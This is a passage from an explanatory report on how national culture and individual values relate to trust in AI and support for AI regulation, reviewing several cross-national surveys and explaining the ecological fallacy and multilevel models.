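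High demand for rules can come from fear or from confidence. Finns trust AI least of the 47 publics and are the most likely to say it needs regulation, which suggests fear. Chinese people trust AI a great deal and also want regulation, perhaps because they expect it to work. Indians trust AI about as much as Chinese people do (5.2 and 5.0 on the 7-point scale) but are among the least likely to say it needs regulation. The two publics are about equally satisfied with current safeguards, so satisfaction can't explain the difference.

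China alone largely hides the expected relation between trust in AI and support for regulation. Across the seven countries, the national averages correlate at −0.45, but without China the correlation would be −0.86. The link between individualism and lower trust is therefore a poor guide to public support for regulation, so b must be estimated separately for regulation.

### Whether uncertainty avoidance does better

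Uncertainty avoidance, another of Hofstede's cultural dimensions, might be more relevant to regulation than individualism. Rules make life more predictable, so people in cultures where the unknown feels threatening may want more of them. Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024), in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, tested this idea with Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance scores and answers from 7,855 people in ten European countries. The answers come from an EU survey conducted in November 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

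When respondents chose the best way to ensure that companies develop AI ethically, 58 per cent said that public policy must intervene and 18 per cent said that the industry could deal with the issues itself. They also said whether they were concerned about three risks of AI: having nobody to complain to when something goes wrong, not knowing who is responsible, and discrimination.

Uncertainty avoidance had no significant overall relation to wanting government regulation, but it had a significant positive relation to preferring self-regulation by industry. The positive relation is surprising, because one would not expect people who feel threatened by the unknown to prefer self-regulation. Taken at face value, the coefficient implies that the odds of preferring self-regulation are three times as high in Poland, which has the highest uncertainty avoidance score of the ten countries, as in Denmark,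 which has the lowest.

Wilczek and colleagues emphasise indirect effects instead. People in countries with high uncertainty avoidance were more likely to worry about having nobody to complain to and about unclear responsibility, and people with either worry were more likely to want government regulation. Worry about unclear responsibility was also associated with more support for self-regulation, but worry about having nobody to complain to was associated with less. An indirect effect can exist without an overall one if another effect cancels it out. But predicting which countries want government regulation depends on the overall relation, which was practically zero.

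Even these results rest on very little. The study controlled for the type of media system by sorting the ten countries into five pairs, such as Denmark with Sweden and Britain with Ireland. The estimates for uncertainty avoidance therefore come only from differences within pairs:

| Pair | Uncertainty avoidance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom and Ireland | 35 and 35 | 0 |
| Germany and Austria | 65 and 70 | 5 |
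| Denmark and Sweden | 23 and 29 | 6 |
| Italy and France | 75 and 86 | 11 |
| Czech Republic and Poland | 74 and 93 | 19 |

About 95 per cent of the variation in uncertainty avoidance among the ten countries is between the pairs, and the control removes it. Two thirds of the remaining variation comes from the difference between Poles and Czechs, who also differ in many other ways.

Without controls, people in countries with higher uncertainty avoidance were slightly less likely to want government regulation (a correlation of −0.14 among individuals) and slightly more likely to prefer self-regulation (0.10). Wealth could explain this, since the countries with the lowest uncertainty avoidance are all rich.

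Wilczek and colleagues did not include individualism, so their study cannot show directly whether it predicts support for regulation better or worse than uncertainty avoidance does. Germany and Britain allow a rough comparison, because they are one point apart on the newest individualism index but Germany scores 30 points higher on uncertainty avoidance. If uncertainty avoidance mattered much, Germans should want clearly more regulation than the British. In the seven-country survey they wanted slightly less, and the two publics had almost the same preference for safety. This is only one pair of countries, but there is little reason to think that culture would explain attitudes to regulation better if it were measured by uncertainty avoidance instead of individualism.

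### Catastrophic risk and pauses in development

AI risk regulation also covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and results about ordinary rules may not apply to these risks. None of the surveys described here compares national opinions on catastrophic risk, a pause in AI development or a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). For example, the 13 risks that the University of Melbourne and KPMG listed range from job loss to system failure, but do not include human extinction or AI escaping human control.

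The closest evidence comes from the part of the seven-country experiment about AI in warfare, which mentioned weapons that can operate with little or no human oversight. There, the preference for safety was 14 points, only slightly more than the 12 points for both the workplace and policing. The preference for international over national rules was 5 points, compared with 2 in each of the other areas. Lundgren and Tallberg connect this to military AI's threat to people across borders, which a catastrophe caused by AI would also pose.

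A question about a pause could separate the arguments better than one about regulation in general. A pause restricts everybody's access to a new technology to avert a shared danger, so the common-good argument should apply fully. It is also a far more drastic use of state power than a labelling rule, so people who distrust the state should object to it more. Both arguments therefore predict a more negative b for a pause than for ordinary rules. The autonomy argument predicts a positive b, because losing control of AI would be the most complete loss of personal autonomy.

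Such a poll would have to cover about 29 countries to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between individualism and support for a pause, and more if researchers also wanted to control for income and regime type. Researchers should ask people to choose between a pause and continued development, and spell out the benefits of each. They should also ask how likely people think a catastrophe is, because low support for a pause could mean either that people reject the idea or that they have never considered the danger.

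## Testing the claim on individuals within countries

All four arguments about culture and AI start from what people value. If the autonomy argument is right, for example, individualists should want more rules for AI than collectivists in the same country. National averages can't show whether they do.

### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a relation between group averages also holds among the members of each group. Typing shows a similar difference. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. In an invented example about AI regulation, three people in each country have a personal individualism score from 0 to 100 and rate their support for regulation from 1 to 7.

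| Country | Individualism of the three people | Their support for regulation | Average individualism | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 30, 40 | 4.2, 4.0, 3.8 | 30 | 4.0 |
| B | 40, 50, 60 | 5.2, 5.0, 4.8 | 50 | 5.0 |
| C | 60, 70, 80 | 6.2, 6.0, 5.8 | 70 | 6.0 |

Support for regulation rises by 0.05 for each point of individualism across countries, but falls by 0.02 per point within every country. Both could be true in reality if, for example, individualist countries had more competent regulators, which made everyone there keener on rules, while individualists everywhere were a little warier of the state. A researcher who surveyed only Country B could just as easily make the opposite mistake and expect individualist countries to want less regulation.

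An ordinary regression on all nine people gives a slope of 0.036, which matches neither the slope between countries nor the slope within them. It is close to the national slope only because 80 per cent of the variation in individualism in this example lies between countries. Real people differ from their compatriots much more than these nine do. *How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture* cites a re-analysis of Hofstede's data by Gerhart and Fang (2005), in which country explained only a small percentage of the differences in individuals' values. If a fifth of the variation in individualism lay between countries, the same two relations would produce a combined slope of −0.006, and individualism would seem irrelevant.

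### How a multilevel model separates the two relations

A multilevel model estimates both relations at once by splitting each person's individualism into the national average and the person's distance from it:

person's support = a + b × national average + w × (own score − national average) + country remainder + personal remainder

b has the same meaning as in the national equation, and w is the difference in support between two people in the same country who are one point apart. In the example, b is 0.05 and w is −0.02. The country remainder covers everything else that raises or lowers support throughout a country. Including it makes the uncertainty of b depend mainly on the number of countries, as it should.

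The model also shows whether people's surroundings matter. The most individualist person in Country A and the least individualist in Country B both score 40, but their support is 3.8 and 5.2 respectively. Personal individualism can't explain this difference of 1.4 points, because the two people have the same score. Dividing the difference by the 20 points between the national averages gives 0.07, which equals b − w and is what researchers call a contextual effect.

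Many studies assign everyone in a country the national individualism score instead of measuring each person's individualism. Gupta, Parra and Dennehy (2021), in *Questioning Racial and Gender Bias in AI-based Recommendations*, advise against this when the outcome is an individual's attitude, since people adopt their country's values to differing degrees. They are right if the claim is about differences between people within a country, but the national score is the correct measure for a claim about differences between countries, as long as the model allows for country differences that the score doesn't explain.

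The model can also let w differ between countries. Jungherr and colleagues used this approach to study support for military AI in their nine-country survey. About 5 per cent of the variation in support lay between countries. Measured differences between respondents statistically accounted for 48 per cent of that, though a country's politics or media may have shaped those differences. Seeing AI as risky had a fairly consistent relation to support in all nine countries. Trust in Russia had almost no relation to support across the nine countries together, but in several European countries people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI.

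### Americans compared with one another

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues ran two online surveys in April and May 2021. One covered 3,524 American adults, selected to match the population on age, gender, race and region. The other covered 425 students finishing an AI course in an online master's programme at Georgia Tech, most of whom also worked in technology. Both groups rated, on 5-point scales, whether AI should be used, whether it should be carefully managed, and whether the government should regulate it.

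The individualism scale had four statements adapted from the work of the legal scholar Dan Kahan. Individualists in this sense believe that people should secure their own well-being without help or interference from society, and they want a small government. This view concerns the state's role and has little to do with the loyalty to family or group that Hofstede's description of collectivism emphasises. A devoted member of a close-knit church, for example, may want the government to do as little as possible. The results therefore bear mainly on the argument from distrust of the state.

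O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analysed the public's answers with a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together, which treated expected benefit as a mediator between values and support for AI. Americans who were more individualist expected more personal benefit from AI and were more supportive of its use. For views on governance, they describe individualism and political orientation as more important than expected benefit, but they do not say in their discussion whether individualism raises or lowers support. A negative link with government regulation would be unsurprising, since the individualism scale already includes questions about government.

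Allowing all four values in the model (individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and scepticism about technology) to influence the outcomes raised the explained share of the variation in support for government regulation from 8 to 20 per cent. The share rose from 9 to 24 per cent for careful management, but only from 46 to 47 per cent for the use of AI, because expected benefit already accounted for most of the explained variation in use. These increases are an upper limit on what individualism alone adds, and the one for use is less reliable because the model fitted that variable poorly.

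The scale also can't cancel out agreement bias, because it uses only positive statements. A version with both positive and negative statements was unreliable in pilot surveys. People who tend to agree with any statement would therefore seem individualist, egalitarian and keen on AI. This might help explain why individualism and egalitarianism were both associated with greater support for AI, which is surprising because they usually go with opposing political views. Agreement bias can't fully explain the results, though, because scepticism about technology was also measured with statements people could simply agree with, and it was associated with less support.

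Within the public, more individualist people were more supportive of using AI, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that values were related to attitudes in similar ways among the technology students. Yet the students were on average about half a standard deviation less individualist than the public, and their support for using AI was 1.17 points higher. Concluding from these averages that individualism makes people reject AI would be an example of the ecological fallacy. Age, income and technical knowledge differ greatly between the groups and are more likely reasons for the gap in average support.

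Gupta and colleagues surveyed 387 people in the United States using a scale that comes closer to measuring group loyalty. The scale is from Srite and Karahanna (2006), who treat culture as something each person "espouses" to a greater or lesser degree. More collectivist respondents were more likely to question AI recommendations that seemed biased by race or gender. Gupta and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that collectivists think about how a decision affects others, which is the common-good argument applied to individuals. The support is limited because the sample was small, the questions concerned an obvious harm, and doubting a biased hiring tool is different from wanting a law against it.

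### Values and opinions of AI in 24 countries

Flanders and Nungsari provide the broadest evidence on individuals. They used the provisional data available in April 2026 from the eighth round of the World Values Survey, for 40,960 people in 24 countries. Fieldwork began in 2024 in 16 of the countries and in 2025 in the other eight. Of those who called AI either good or bad for humanity, 57 per cent called it good.

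The researchers first sorted people by their values and social position, using 243 survey questions and leaving out opinions of AI. An algorithm grouped people with similar answers into 11 profiles, each containing 5 to 18 per cent of the sample. The researchers then looked at what each group thought of AI. Including those opinions from the start would have guaranteed groups of enthusiasts and sceptics.

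The least favourable profile was "religious social traditionalists", with 49.1 per cent saying AI is good, and the most favourable was "secular private-choice individualists", with 62.2 per cent. But the profiles explained only 0.7 per cent of the variation among individuals, because a typical profile was only about 4 points from the average, while opinions within every profile were deeply split. Guessing that everyone thinks AI is good would be right 57.4 per cent of the time. Knowing each person's profile would change that guess only for the religious social traditionalists, and would raise the success rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

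Individualist values had no consistent relationship with attitudes to AI either. "Secular cosmopolitan choice liberals" come closest to the newest national index's definition of individualist, because they are secular, tolerant of other people's choices and open to outsiders. Only 54.1 per cent of them thought AI was good, which was below average and 8 percentage points lower than among secular private-choice individualists. In three religious profiles, about 60 per cent thought so. Country may partly explain the cosmopolitan liberals' lower figure, since a third of them were Canadian.

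The exact profiles depend on technical choices. When Flanders and Nungsari rebuilt them using an equal number of people from each country, many respondents changed groups and the range widened to between 50.5 and 67.6 per cent. The profiles still explained only about 1 per cent of the variation, so the main result holds.

### Optimism about science, and its limits

Answers to 287 separate questions predicted opinions better than the profiles did. Flanders and Nungsari trained a machine-learning model on part of the sample and tested it on the rest. Given one person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, the model ranked the first higher about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Values and circumstances therefore matter more than the profiles suggest, but no single dimension such as individualism captures them.

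The best predictor was whether people thought science and technology make the world better or worse. In models fitted separately for each of the 24 countries, it was among the ten strongest predictors at least once in every country. It is useful for forecasting, but it isn't a measure of individualism, and it explains less than it seems to because people who think technology in general does good will tend to say the same of AI.

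The relations also transferred unevenly between countries. When the researchers trained a model on 23 countries and tested it on the one left out, its average score fell to 65 per cent, with results ranging from 48 per cent, slightly below guessing, to 75 per cent. Models trained on a country's own people averaged 73 per cent, so opinions within countries were not simply random. The factors that go with a good opinion of AI in one country may not do so in another, and a single value of w for the whole world would hide this.

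Flanders and Nungsari then sorted the countries into three groups by their mix of profiles and their average values. The last column shows how much more likely people were to think AI is good if they were one standard deviation more optimistic about science than otherwise similar people in their country.

| Group | Countries | Think AI is good, of those who said good or bad | Effect of science optimism |
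|---|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% | Unclear |
| Mixed | Bolivia, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Guatemala, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% | 8.0 points |
| Secular-emancipative | Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0% | 14.3 points |

The secular-emancipative group is in the middle in its opinion of AI, but it should be the least favourable if individualism steadily lowered opinions of AI. Models trained elsewhere did worst in the four countries in the first group, scoring below 55 per cent in each.

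These models compare people with their compatriots and give every country its own baseline. That removes all national differences, so the models estimate w but not b. In the secular-emancipative group, people further from religious authority and family obligation were more favourable to AI, while people with a stronger sense of autonomy and more political involvement were slightly less favourable. Both sets of traits could count as individualism, but their associations with attitudes to AI run in opposite directions.

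People with liberal views on personal matters, such as divorce and contraception, tended to have better opinions of AI in the first two groups but not in the third. Only the result for the mixed group was statistically significant, and the difference between the groups disappeared in the 16 countries surveyed from 2024 onward. The analysis was exploratory, so this pattern is a hypothesis for a later study to test.

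### People who have not heard of AI

The main results leave out 4,730 people who said they had not heard of AI, 1,963 who answered "don't know" and 464 who gave no answer or whose answer was unavailable. Together they make up 17 per cent of the sample, and their share differs between groups. Among people who either gave an opinion or had not heard of AI, 82.5 per cent of the religious-traditional group gave an opinion, compared with 94.2 per cent of the secular-emancipative group.

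Leaving out people who hadn't heard of AI changes which group looks most enthusiastic. When they are included, roughly 54 per cent of the religious-traditional group thought AI was good, compared with 50 per cent of the mixed group and 57 per cent of the secular-emancipative group, so the most traditional countries no longer come first. Both calculations are valid, but including these people comes closer to describing the public, because leaving them out describes only people with an opinion.

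"Don't know" is harder to classify, because someone can follow the subject closely and still be undecided. Flanders and Nungsari therefore kept it separate from "not heard". Counting it as having no opinion would change the estimated share of people able to judge AI by as much as 32 percentage points. No one in Morocco or Singapore was recorded as not having heard of AI, possibly because of how interviewers asked the question there.

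Flanders and Nungsari's results are closest to the evidence on trust and worry. The answers don't measure support for regulation, since people who think AI is good for humanity may want strict rules to keep it that way. Flanders and Nungsari also avoid calling the answers "support" and "opposition".

### Autonomy, relatedness and trust

A more direct test of the autonomy argument would be to check whether people who feel that technology takes away their control trust AI less. *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this, using an autumn 2024 survey of 11,259 users of AI and other smart technology. The survey measured autonomy, the feeling of acting by one's own choice when using new technology, and relatedness, the feeling that technology brings one closer to other people. These scales measure how well technology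 satisfies two psychological needs. They don't measure individualism, because a person can care a great deal about autonomy and still feel that technology leaves them none.

Relatedness predicted trust in AI in all 12 countries, with standardised coefficients from 0.19 in Italy to 0.40 in Poland. The link was no weaker in individualist countries. The coefficient was 0.32 in the United States and Germany, 0.31 in South Africa and 0.26 in Brazil. Autonomy predicted trust in only four countries, marked with an asterisk below.

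| Country | Average autonomy (3 to 21) | Average trust in AI (1 to 7) | Coefficient of autonomy within the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0.06 |
| Finland | 16.6 | 3.4 | 0.10* |
| Ireland | 16.5 | 3.0 | 0.24* |
| Poland | 16.0 | 3.2 | 0.11* |
| United States | 15.3 | 3.4 | 0.05 |
| France | 15.3 | 3.2 | −0.02 |
| Italy | 15.3 | 3.3 | −0.04 |
| Brazil | 14.7 | 4.6 | −0.02 |
| Portugal | 14.6 | 3.8 | 0.04 |
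| South Africa | 14.1 | 4.5 | −0.09* |
| Australia | 14.0 | 3.5 | −0.02 |
| Japan | 13.2 | 3.8 | −0.03 |

Differences between countries are a poor guide to how autonomy and trust in AI are related among individuals. Across the 12 countries, average autonomy and average trust have a significant correlation of −0.64, so countries where people feel more in control of technology tend to trust AI less. But within Ireland, which has the lowest average trust, people who feel more in control trust AI more. The same is true in Finland and Poland.

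Question wording could produce part of this pattern. The relatedness item that Cvetkovic and colleagues quote is positive, while the autonomy item they quote is a complaint that new technologies make people do things they don't want to do. People who tend to agree with any statement would therefore score higher on relatedness and lower on autonomy. If they also gave higher trust ratings, relatedness would look more important than it is, and autonomy less important.

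The regressions also control for positive attitudes to AI. If feeling in control makes people like AI and therefore trust it, adjusting for those attitudes removes part of autonomy's effect on trust, so the autonomy coefficients are too small. The results are weak evidence for the autonomy argument in a few countries and don't rule it out elsewhere.

### When culture changes what matters to people

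Culture might also affect how strongly other considerations influence people, which is called moderation. Srite and Karahanna tested this for technology in general and found that other people's expectations had more influence on the intentions of individuals high in uncertainty avoidance.

For AI, Flanders and Nungsari cite a 2026 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied traffic cameras. It found that national culture affects how strongly several factors predict people's attitudes to adopting AI and their intention to adopt it.

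The claim about moderation is separate from the claim about b. Suppose friends' opinions of AI sway people more in collectivist countries. Enthusiastic friends would then raise adoption more there, and wary friends would lower it more, so average adoption could be the same in collectivist and individualist countries. The meta-analysis also concerns people's own use of AI, so it provides little evidence about attitudes to surveillance or regulation.

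### What remains of the national claim

Personal values of the kind that Flanders and Nungsari measured are too weakly related to opinions of AI to explain the largest gaps between countries. A country made up entirely of people with the profile most favourable to AI in their study would differ by 13 percentage points from one made up entirely of people with the least favourable, if each profile kept its average opinion. In the 47-country study, Nigeria and Finland differed by 54 points in willingness to trust AI. The studies asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the gap has other causes.

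Weak relations among individuals do not refute the national claim, because living in an individualist society could affect everyone in it, including collectivists, through schools, laws and news media. With such a contextual effect, b could be large even if w were zero. The explanation would then have to involve institutions and shared habits, not just the value individualists place on autonomy. The effect would also be harder to distinguish from those of national income and regime type, which are also shared by everyone in a country.

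One step in the autonomy argument about support for regulation holds among individuals. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see AI as riskier prefer safety over innovation more strongly. The argument also requires that more individualistic people see AI as a risk, which has not been shown, and the American evidence suggests the opposite. Testing this would be relatively cheap. A survey of 1,000 people in a single country can estimate a correlation to within about 0.06, and a few questions on child-rearing and personal independence would measure individualism without asking about government. Repeating the survey in about 40 countries would give estimates of both b and w from the same people.
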